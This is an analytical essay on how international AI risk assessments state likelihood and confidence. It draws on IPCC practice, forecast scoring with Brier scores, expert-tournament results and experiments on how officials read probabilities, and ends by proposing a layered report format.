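By mid-2026, leading developers were restricting models that exceeded risk thresholds. According to the UN panel, companies set these thresholds themselves, without standardized tests or outside verification. "Below our threshold" can therefore mean different levels of risk at different companies. A risk report would be easier to judge if it gave the threshold, the test results, and separate estimates from company staff and outside reviewers.

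The UN panel uses similar wording when it warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. Officials need to know how often agents break instructions, in which settings, and how much harm results.

### Arguments about a common scale

AI assessments could adopt scales like the IPCC's, but their writers have good reasons to hesitate, one of which is politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the safety report. Writing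 that "experts disagree" avoids the objections that a stated 15% chance of disaster would invite from any government that hosts AI companies.

However, both groups of authors had full discretion over what they published. Unlike IPCC authors, they didn't need governments to approve a summary, so they could publish an unwelcome number.

A second worry is that AI changes too fast for published probabilities to stay accurate. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. They cite a forecast of a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. By mid-2026, the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers was 88%. The UN panel concedes that in this field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". But verbal descriptions also go out of date. Attaching a date to a probability at least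 helps readers notice when it needs updating, whereas a word like "plausible" can stay in a report for years after the evidence has changed.

The hardest objection to answer is that there are no past losses of control from which to estimate a likelihood, so even a defined likelihood word could suggest false precision. This is a strong argument against a single official probability of extinction. It is a much weaker argument against rating the evidence and the agreement separately, since "limited evidence, low agreement" contains no number. Assessments could also still publish experts' own estimates as a record of what they believe.

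A common scale would also let readers compare reports over time. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, the UN panel found no assurance that humans could reliably keep AI agents under control "today". Experts may have become more worried, or the two groups may have been answering different questions. If both reports had used the same definition and scale, a minister could have told which explanation was right.

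Authors would have to rewrite many vague claims before they could rate them on a scale. "AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" would need a date, a list of tasks and a measure of automation. Some findings would turn out to be too vague to rate, which is useful to discover before publication.

The UN panel could try this before its first comprehensive report in 2027. It plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and it can still update its September brief, which it published unedited. Its later brief on how countries can build AI capacity would have been an easier start. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes that brief's claims that AI tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. Researchers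 can test both claims now, so the panel's members could rate the evidence separately, compare their ratings, and see how far they disagree before applying the same method to extinction risk.

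## Whether experts' stated probabilities match what happens

Every claim the UN panel makes could be clear to all its readers and still be wrong. A fixed vocabulary makes forecasts comparable, but to learn whether they are accurate, somebody has to wait for the outcomes and check the forecasts against what happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

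Suppose a payments network has an outage in three of ten months. Ana gives a 30% chance every month, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Ben gives 90% in the three months with outages and 10% in the other seven, and scores 0.01. He is less well calibrated than Ana, because his 90% events happened every time and his 10% events never did. But he is far more useful to a bank, because his forecasts show which months to prepare for. Statisticians call this ability to tell the outage months from the others discrimination.

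Likelihood words are hard to score. If a report calls an event "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense (0–33%) and the event happens, the forecast's Brier score could be anything from 0.45 to 1.

Intelligence agencies have shown that numerical forecasts can build up a useful record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified. Adjusting the probabilities removed much of the error, but an agency needs a large number of outcomes to work out such an adjustment.

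A much larger study covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A risk panel therefore cannot assume that good calibration on everyday questions carries over to the questions that matter most to it.

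### First results from the 2022 tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute checked what probability participants had given to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
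| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

One surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, because events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all of them.

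The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts expected 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so an official who heard only the overall result would miss this difference.

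Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such algorithms predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. This is a good reason for a report to print a pooled figure beside the separate estimates, at least for questions of this kind.

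The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So far, neither the worried nor the skeptical participants have been clearly more accurate. AI progress surprised the AI experts less, but this is weak evidence for their higher risk estimates. It rests on four questions about test results, and a system's ability to win a mathematics medal doesn't show that people will lose control of it.

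### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that it could score sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and policy specialists. Differences between these four groups' forecasts of AI's near-term progress and adoption were small and rarely statistically significant.

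Experts on one panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved when the panel answered. A quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the optimistic quarter will have Brier scores below 0.04 on this question and the pessimistic quarter will have scores above 0.49, where lower is better.

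Todd, who is on the panel, found that most forecasters had been too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. However, Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster can be wrong about what AI systems can do and right about the economy, so a single accuracy score for "AI" would be misleading.

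Not every AI forecast is too low. In a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked panelists to forecast a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models: how long a software task takes a skilled person if AI can complete it 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to both forecasts. METR also measures the tasks that AI completes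 half the time, which are much longer, so comparing the forecasts with those results would greatly overstate the panelists' error.

### Were the experts four years late on FrontierMath?

The international safety report's forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 came from LEAP. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a score of 88%, but on a different version of the test, so the result may not mean that AI is more than four years ahead of the forecast.

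The 75% is a predicted score, not a probability. Each expert gave the score they thought the best AI was equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the median answer was 75%. Both the forecast and the UN panel's figure refer to Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems. About a quarter of these are near undergraduate level, half need graduate training, and the rest need a specialist.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, released a new version after an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five deleted ones in a set that had contained 300. The best scores before and after were:

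| Date | Version | Best score on Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original | 19% |
| End of 2025 | Original | 40% |
| First half of 2026 | Original | 50% |
| June 2026 | Corrected | 87% |
| September 2026 | Corrected | 94% |

The 50% was a record set by GPT-5.4 Pro, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The 40% and 94% are from Todd. Neither Todd nor the UN panel mentions the change of version, but the panel's 88% almost certainly comes from the corrected problems.

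If all 128 faulty problems had a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the original test (172 out of 300), and the experts' forecast of 75% could not have come true. The corrections also account for part of the jump from 50% to 87%, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores rose "across the board".

Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the organizers are supposed to have models tested on the original set from April 2025, or to decide with the help of outside experts if that is impossible. Following the rules literally and using the original set could make the forecast look too high, even though AI had passed the level the experts presumably had in mind.

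Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had already reached 40% a year earlier. Errors in the original test can only have lowered that score, so most panelists clearly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI's privileged access to many of the problems doesn't explain the result, because the model that scored 87% in June came from Anthropic.

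The case supports the claim that the typical expert expected this level of performance years later than it came. It doesn't support a precise score for the forecast, and it is no evidence about whether the same experts' probabilities of a disaster are accurate.

### Why quiet years prove so little

Forecasters can check predictions about benchmark results every few months, but may wait decades for a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an attack on payment systems at 1% and another at 10%. The first therefore gives a 99% chance to a year without an attack, and the second gives it 90%. If no attack happens that year, the evidence favors the first forecaster by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

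If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1% and another puts it at 10%, each year without an attack favors the 1% forecaster by a factor of 1.1. It would take about 32 such years to favor that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single attack would favor the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1, canceling about 24 years without one. If the two forecasts were 0.1% and 1%, it would take about 330 years without an attack to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

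The calculation also assumes that each year is an independent test of the same risk. If criminals' tools improve every few months, the risk changes, and a quiet 2026 is weak evidence about 2029. Counting 32 countries in one year doesn't add much evidence when their banks use the same software, because their outcomes are linked.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check. Nobody could score them if extinction happened, and people who worry about it mostly expect it after 2030. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters both gave such low probabilities of extinction by 2030 that survival until then will favor the superforecasters' forecasts by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.0002 to 1.

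Panels can learn more by asking about events that could precede a disaster. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts by 9 to 1. But the question tests beliefs about AI's capabilities, and people who agree about those can still disagree about the danger.

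Organizers could also test how experts use small probabilities by collecting many low-probability forecasts. If experts give a 1% chance to each of 500 separate events, such as particular companies suffering a particular kind of breach, about five should happen. If 25 do, events the experts rate at 1% are happening about 5% of the time, and readers have reason to doubt their other 1% forecasts. This test can't show that experts understand a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

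### Weighting experts by their record

Some organizers give more weight to experts who did well on earlier questions, or on test questions whose answers the organizers already know. The weights can change the average a great deal. In the blackout example, the average is about 15% if the security specialists (20%) receive three-quarters of the weight, and about 5% if the power engineers (0.1%) do.

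Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare experts from different disciplines, because some disciplines forecast easier things. An engineer might forecast whether a city will have a power cut each day. Cuts happen on 1% of days, and she always says 1%, so her score is about 0.01 (lower is better). A security specialist might forecast whether newly found software flaws will be exploited, which happens half the time. He always says either 80% or 20%, and the outcome he rates more likely happens four times out of five. His score is 0.16, which looks 16 times as bad as hers. But she only repeated the base rate, while he did better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50%.

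It is fairer to compare each forecaster with a simple rule for the same questions, such as the base rate or the current trend. The specialist is 36% better than the rule, and the engineer is no better than it. This doesn't show that the specialist knows more about blackouts, because his record is about whether attackers get in, and the two disciplines disagree about what the safety equipment does after that.

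Lawyers and many social scientists would have no forecasting record to judge them by. They may study whether a hiring program treats applicants unfairly, or who should be held responsible for the damage, and yes-or-no questions with a closing date capture little of that work. If the organizers treat a missing record as a bad one, those disciplines will count for almost nothing in the pooled figure. Forecasting accuracy also doesn't help settle disputes about values.

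Asking every discipline the same questions removes some of the unfairness, and LEAP already does this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute plans to identify its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. Their views will be worth reading, but with a few dozen related questions, luck could put someone near the top. The tournament also gives no reason yet to think that near-term accuracy carries over to estimates for 2100.

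Until the experts' record is longer, a panel would do better to print it than to use it to weight their answers. The blackout panel might write, "On 40 shared questions about cyberattacks, the specialists beat the trend by 15% and the engineers matched it. Neither group has a record on grid failures caused by AI." An official could then trust the specialists more on whether attackers will get in, and still ask the engineers to prove that their equipment works.

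## What policymakers take from these formats

A panel with an excellent forecasting record can still fail if officials misread its report. Most of the reading experiments described so far tested members of the public on single sentences. Officials read longer documents, usually start with a view of their own, and may have to defend their government's position. A few researchers have tested officials directly.

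### Climate negotiators and 30 models

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, describe an experiment with 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, and eight of those headed delegations. The researchers asked each policymaker for the probability that the planet would warm by less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or more than 4 °C by 2100. They then showed forecasts from 30 climate models for one path of future emissions, and asked again. Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random:

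- a box with the models' average and the range that held the middle 90% of their forecasts
- the same box, plus a dot for each model outside that range
- the same box, plus a dot for every model

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved toward them, and 18% kept their original answers. Overall, their second answers were closer to their first answers than to the models' forecasts. Those who saw all 30 dots were more likely to move toward the forecasts, except for warming above 4 °C. The policymakers considered the three charts about equally credible, so the extra detail didn't make the science look weaker.

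This is good evidence that officials can use a display of separate estimates. However, the dots represented models, which lack the professions and reputations that experts have. Bosetti and colleagues also measured whether people moved toward the forecasts, not whether they could tell how far apart the models were. Half the experts on the blackout panel estimated 20% and half estimated 0.1%, so there is no common forecast to move toward. The exception for the highest temperatures is also a concern, because the most serious AI hazards are extreme outcomes too.

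The researchers repeated the experiment with business students preparing for a mock climate negotiation. The students started with similar expectations, moved further toward the forecasts, and responded about equally to all three charts. A panel that tested its charts only on students might therefore conclude that the format makes no difference.

Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, although the four ranges covered every possibility. Studies of doctors, lawyers and options traders have found the same problem. If officials will need to combine probabilities from a report, the report should include the combined figures.

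The negotiators' answers were further from the forecasts than the other policymakers' answers. The researchers suggest that negotiators may hesitate to depart from their country's position, and a better chart is unlikely to change that.

### Officials given words or numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific and push officials into rash decisions. They gave 208 national security officials, mostly military officers, three hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some officials read the probabilities as words and the rest as percentages.

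In the middle version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in a certain compound. If they were, soldiers were "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive. A failed raid would almost certainly lead to their execution. Another 199 officials read only this version. Everyone rated their support for acting on a seven-point scale:

| Sample | Scenarios | Change in support when readers saw numbers |
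|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 208 officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All | −0.45 |

The first group's result for the rescue could have been due to chance, since it was the only significant one among nine combinations of topic and version. The second group's results make that less likely. In that group, numbers also raised support for waiting for more information, from 3.14 to 4.11. But the results for officials don't show that numbers reduce support for risky action in general.

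Friedman and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Numbers may make readers more cautious because they can combine the probabilities of each step. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52%. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much more promising. The extra caution isn't always an advantage, because people can also die because of a delay.

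Numbers did have a drawback for people making their own estimates. The 208 officials also answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven likelihood words. Those who used percentages chose extreme values more often, and their Brier scores were 14% worse on average. Most of the gap came from the weakest performers, and it was not statistically significant among the better half of the officials. The gap also depends on how the researchers converted words into numbers, and one alternative conversion cut it to 6%.

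A much larger study suggests this drawback may be small. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were far too sure of themselves, and their biases were similar whether they used words or numbers. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision.

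An official who reads that a disaster "may" happen has to guess the probability, and these results suggest that the guess will often be too extreme. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. A panel could begin its briefings with similar training, though it would have to find out whether the training also helps officials when they read a report.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

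Authors may hesitate to publish a range because they expect readers to trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or global warming since 1880. They rated their trust from 1 to 7:

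| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, while the verbal statement reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, but the verbal statement lowered it more than three times as much. In their October 2019 test on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain but didn't reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

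In one experiment, a range beside a central figure didn't significantly reduce readers' trust in the number, but a range alone did. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, probably because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. Reports that rely on such words may keep readers' trust only because readers miss the uncertainty.

The verbal statement didn't indicate how large the error might be, so readers had some reason to be wary of it. But in another experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers of an AI report may likewise notice that a range exists without taking in its width. A report that gives "0.1–20%" could add that the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest.

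These experiments concerned facts about the past and present, and the evidence on forecasts is less reassuring. According to *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, one study found that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. Readers also interpret ranges differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

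A panel that reports a range beside its central estimate usually loses little trust. It may lose more if it reports open disagreement, because people tend to find sources that contradict each other less credible than vague sources that agree.

### Are the summaries unreadable?

Critics of calibrated language complain that it produces documents nobody outside science can read. The Flesch Reading Ease score is one measure of readability, with 100 meaning very easy. Pacific Standard's *Who Can Understand This Climate Change Report?* gives scores for the 20 summaries for policymakers in the IPCC's first five assessments. They averaged about 20, compared with about 40 for coverage in quality newspapers and 50 for tabloids. One summary on mitigation scored 6.7.

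Katharine Mach, who has worked on IPCC assessments, disputed the criticism. According to Carnegie Science, she and her colleagues used several measures and found the summaries no harder to read than other science documents, including some written by professional writers for the public. Both findings can be true, because one team compared the summaries with newspapers and the other with science writing, but a minister with only 20 minutes to read probably needs something closer to a newspaper.

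The Flesch score depends only on sentence length and syllables per word. "It may go wrong" would get an excellent score, even though an official would learn almost nothing from it. To judge whether a report hedges too much, someone has to examine how its authors express doubt.

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 likelihood and confidence terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. In the report's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain terms on each scale made up no more than 8% of the total in any part of the report. The paper calls this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrasts it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

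The count doesn't prove that the authors were evasive, because they use these terms mainly for open questions and can leave them out where the facts are settled. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. That sentence contains no term from either scale, so it wouldn't be counted. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also point out that the IPCC's rules encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with grave consequences, which adds weaker terms to the total. An AI panel that covered catastrophes properly would get a similar result.

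IPCC summaries use too many calibrated uncertainty terms. They averaged 4.3 per page in the 2007 assessment and about 11 per page in the 2019 reports on land and on oceans and ice. Few readers can weigh 11 separate judgments on a page, even when each term is carefully defined.

### What government approval leaves out

When governments go through an IPCC summary line by line, the authors decide whether each proposed amendment is scientifically correct, according to GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. This should keep out false statements, but it protects less well against vague ones, because a finding can usually be worded in several ways that are all true, some vaguer than others.

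Suppose delegates are discussing the blackout panel's finding. The scientists could truthfully accept any of these versions:

1. "Security specialists put the chance at 20% and power engineers put it at 0.1%."
2. "Experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 20%."
3. "Experts differ on the likelihood of a blackout."
4. "A blackout cannot be excluded."

A government that wants to avoid new rules for its AI companies might push for the fourth version. One that wants strict rules might prefer "the chance could be as high as 20%", which is equally true and also hides the engineers' view. If the two governments compromise on the third version, a reader will know that a dispute exists but not how large it is or who is on each side.

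IPCC authors remove much of the doubt before the delegates meet. They leave out most low-certainty findings, and some said it was common to merge several findings, each with its own rating, into a broader one with a single rating. An AI panel might have high confidence that criminals use AI to write malicious code, and low confidence that they can use it to attack a power grid. If it merged these into "medium confidence that AI helps criminals attack infrastructure", officials wouldn't know that the doubt was about the grid.

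Approval doesn't always make a summary sound more certain. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found about the same mix of strong and weak terms in the summary of the 2013 physical science report as in its chapters. Counting terms also can't show whether a particular disagreement made it from the chapters into the summary. Gabriel Chan, who worked on an IPCC report, told Inside Climate News that Mach's study had not examined how well the summaries represent the full reports. He and several colleagues have recommended giving scientists and policymakers more time together before the approval session.

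The two international AI assessments of 2026 didn't need governments' approval. If a later one does, its organizers could publish the experts' separate estimates in a table before governments negotiate the summary, and leave that table out of the negotiation. Delegates could still weaken the summary, but journalists and officials could compare it with the table.

### When an AI model writes the summary

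An official who has no time to read the summary can ask an AI model for a shorter one. The model then has to keep the report's likelihood and confidence terms. Researchers have tested some of the skills this requires.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models sets of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting system. The models had to describe each set with one of the seven main IPCC likelihood terms and one of seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its words followed the order of the underlying values, with a penalty for leaving words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain",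 however scattered the probabilities were.

The uncertainty test was harsh. Even the most scattered sets came from distributions with a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might have called all of them fairly certain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Each distribution also had a single peak, so the results don't show whether the models would detect a split panel, such as one with half its values at 0.1% and half at 20%.

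Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the confidence levels from 300 IPCC statements and asked models to restore them. Without a search tool, the best model was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people who weren't climate experts. Most models overestimated confidence, especially where the IPCC had assigned "low" or "medium", and more time to reason made this worse. With web search, the best model was right 89.3% of the time, perhaps because it could find the original statements. If a summary leaves out "low confidence", a reader can't rely on an AI model to infer it from the rest of the sentence.

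Neither team asked models to summarize a long report, and newer models may do better on both tests. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite Jackson and others (2025), who found that models were less likely to put a probability into words when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If the same happens in summaries, models could be most likely to leave out the probabilities for the worst hazards.

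Before publication, a panel could ask several models to summarize its draft in 100 words, then count how many summaries keep both groups' estimates and name the groups. If many don't, the panel could put both estimates in the same sentence, which might make a model less likely to drop one.

### A report in three layers

IPCC reports already present findings at several levels of detail. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) lists a full report, a technical summary and a summary for policymakers for each working group. In its fifth assessment, completed in 2014, the IPCC also used headline statements, which it described to BusinessGreen as a two-page summary of the summary for policymakers. Readers who stop at the headlines get the main conclusions but may have to read the chapters to learn who disagrees.

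An AI panel could instead put the disagreement in the first line and use the other layers to explain it. For the blackout, the entry might be:

1. **Finding:** "The chance of an AI-assisted national blackout by 2030 is about 20% or about 0.1%, depending on which experts are right."
2. **Estimates by group:** "Computer security specialists say 20% (5 of 5), and power engineers say 0.1% (5 of 5)."
3. **Reason and missing evidence:** "The engineers expect mechanical safety equipment to confine any failure to one region. The specialists doubt that it would withstand an attack. A test of the equipment on one regional grid would narrow the gap."

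This takes 72 words, while "A national blackout is unlikely (low confidence)" takes seven. Entries of this length for 24 hazards would fill about four pages (more than 1,700 words), compared with less than half a page for the short version. The panel could save space by giving all three layers only to contested hazards. With six of those, and a line of about 20 words for each of the other 18, the list would fit on two pages. But the panel would need to define "contested" before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, authors could shorten an entry to avoid an embarrassing dispute.

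Researchers have tested parts of this format, but none of the experiments described here tested all of it on officials:

| Part | Closest evidence | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the first line | Readers came closer to the IPCC's meanings when the numbers were in the sentence | Giving officials two conflicting numbers in one line |
| Estimates by group | Climate policymakers made better use of forecasts when they saw every model | Naming groups of experts who disagree |
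| Reason and missing evidence | In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, researchers could identify what divided the two sides | Using a short explanation to protect trust or guide spending |

A direct test of the layered entries would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the entries to half of a group of officials and a conventional summary of the same findings to the other half. They would then ask all the officials to say who disagrees, about what and by how much, and to divide a budget among the hazards. If 50% of one half and 70% of the other could describe the disagreement correctly, about 190 officials would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bosetti and colleagues recruited more than that at a single conference.
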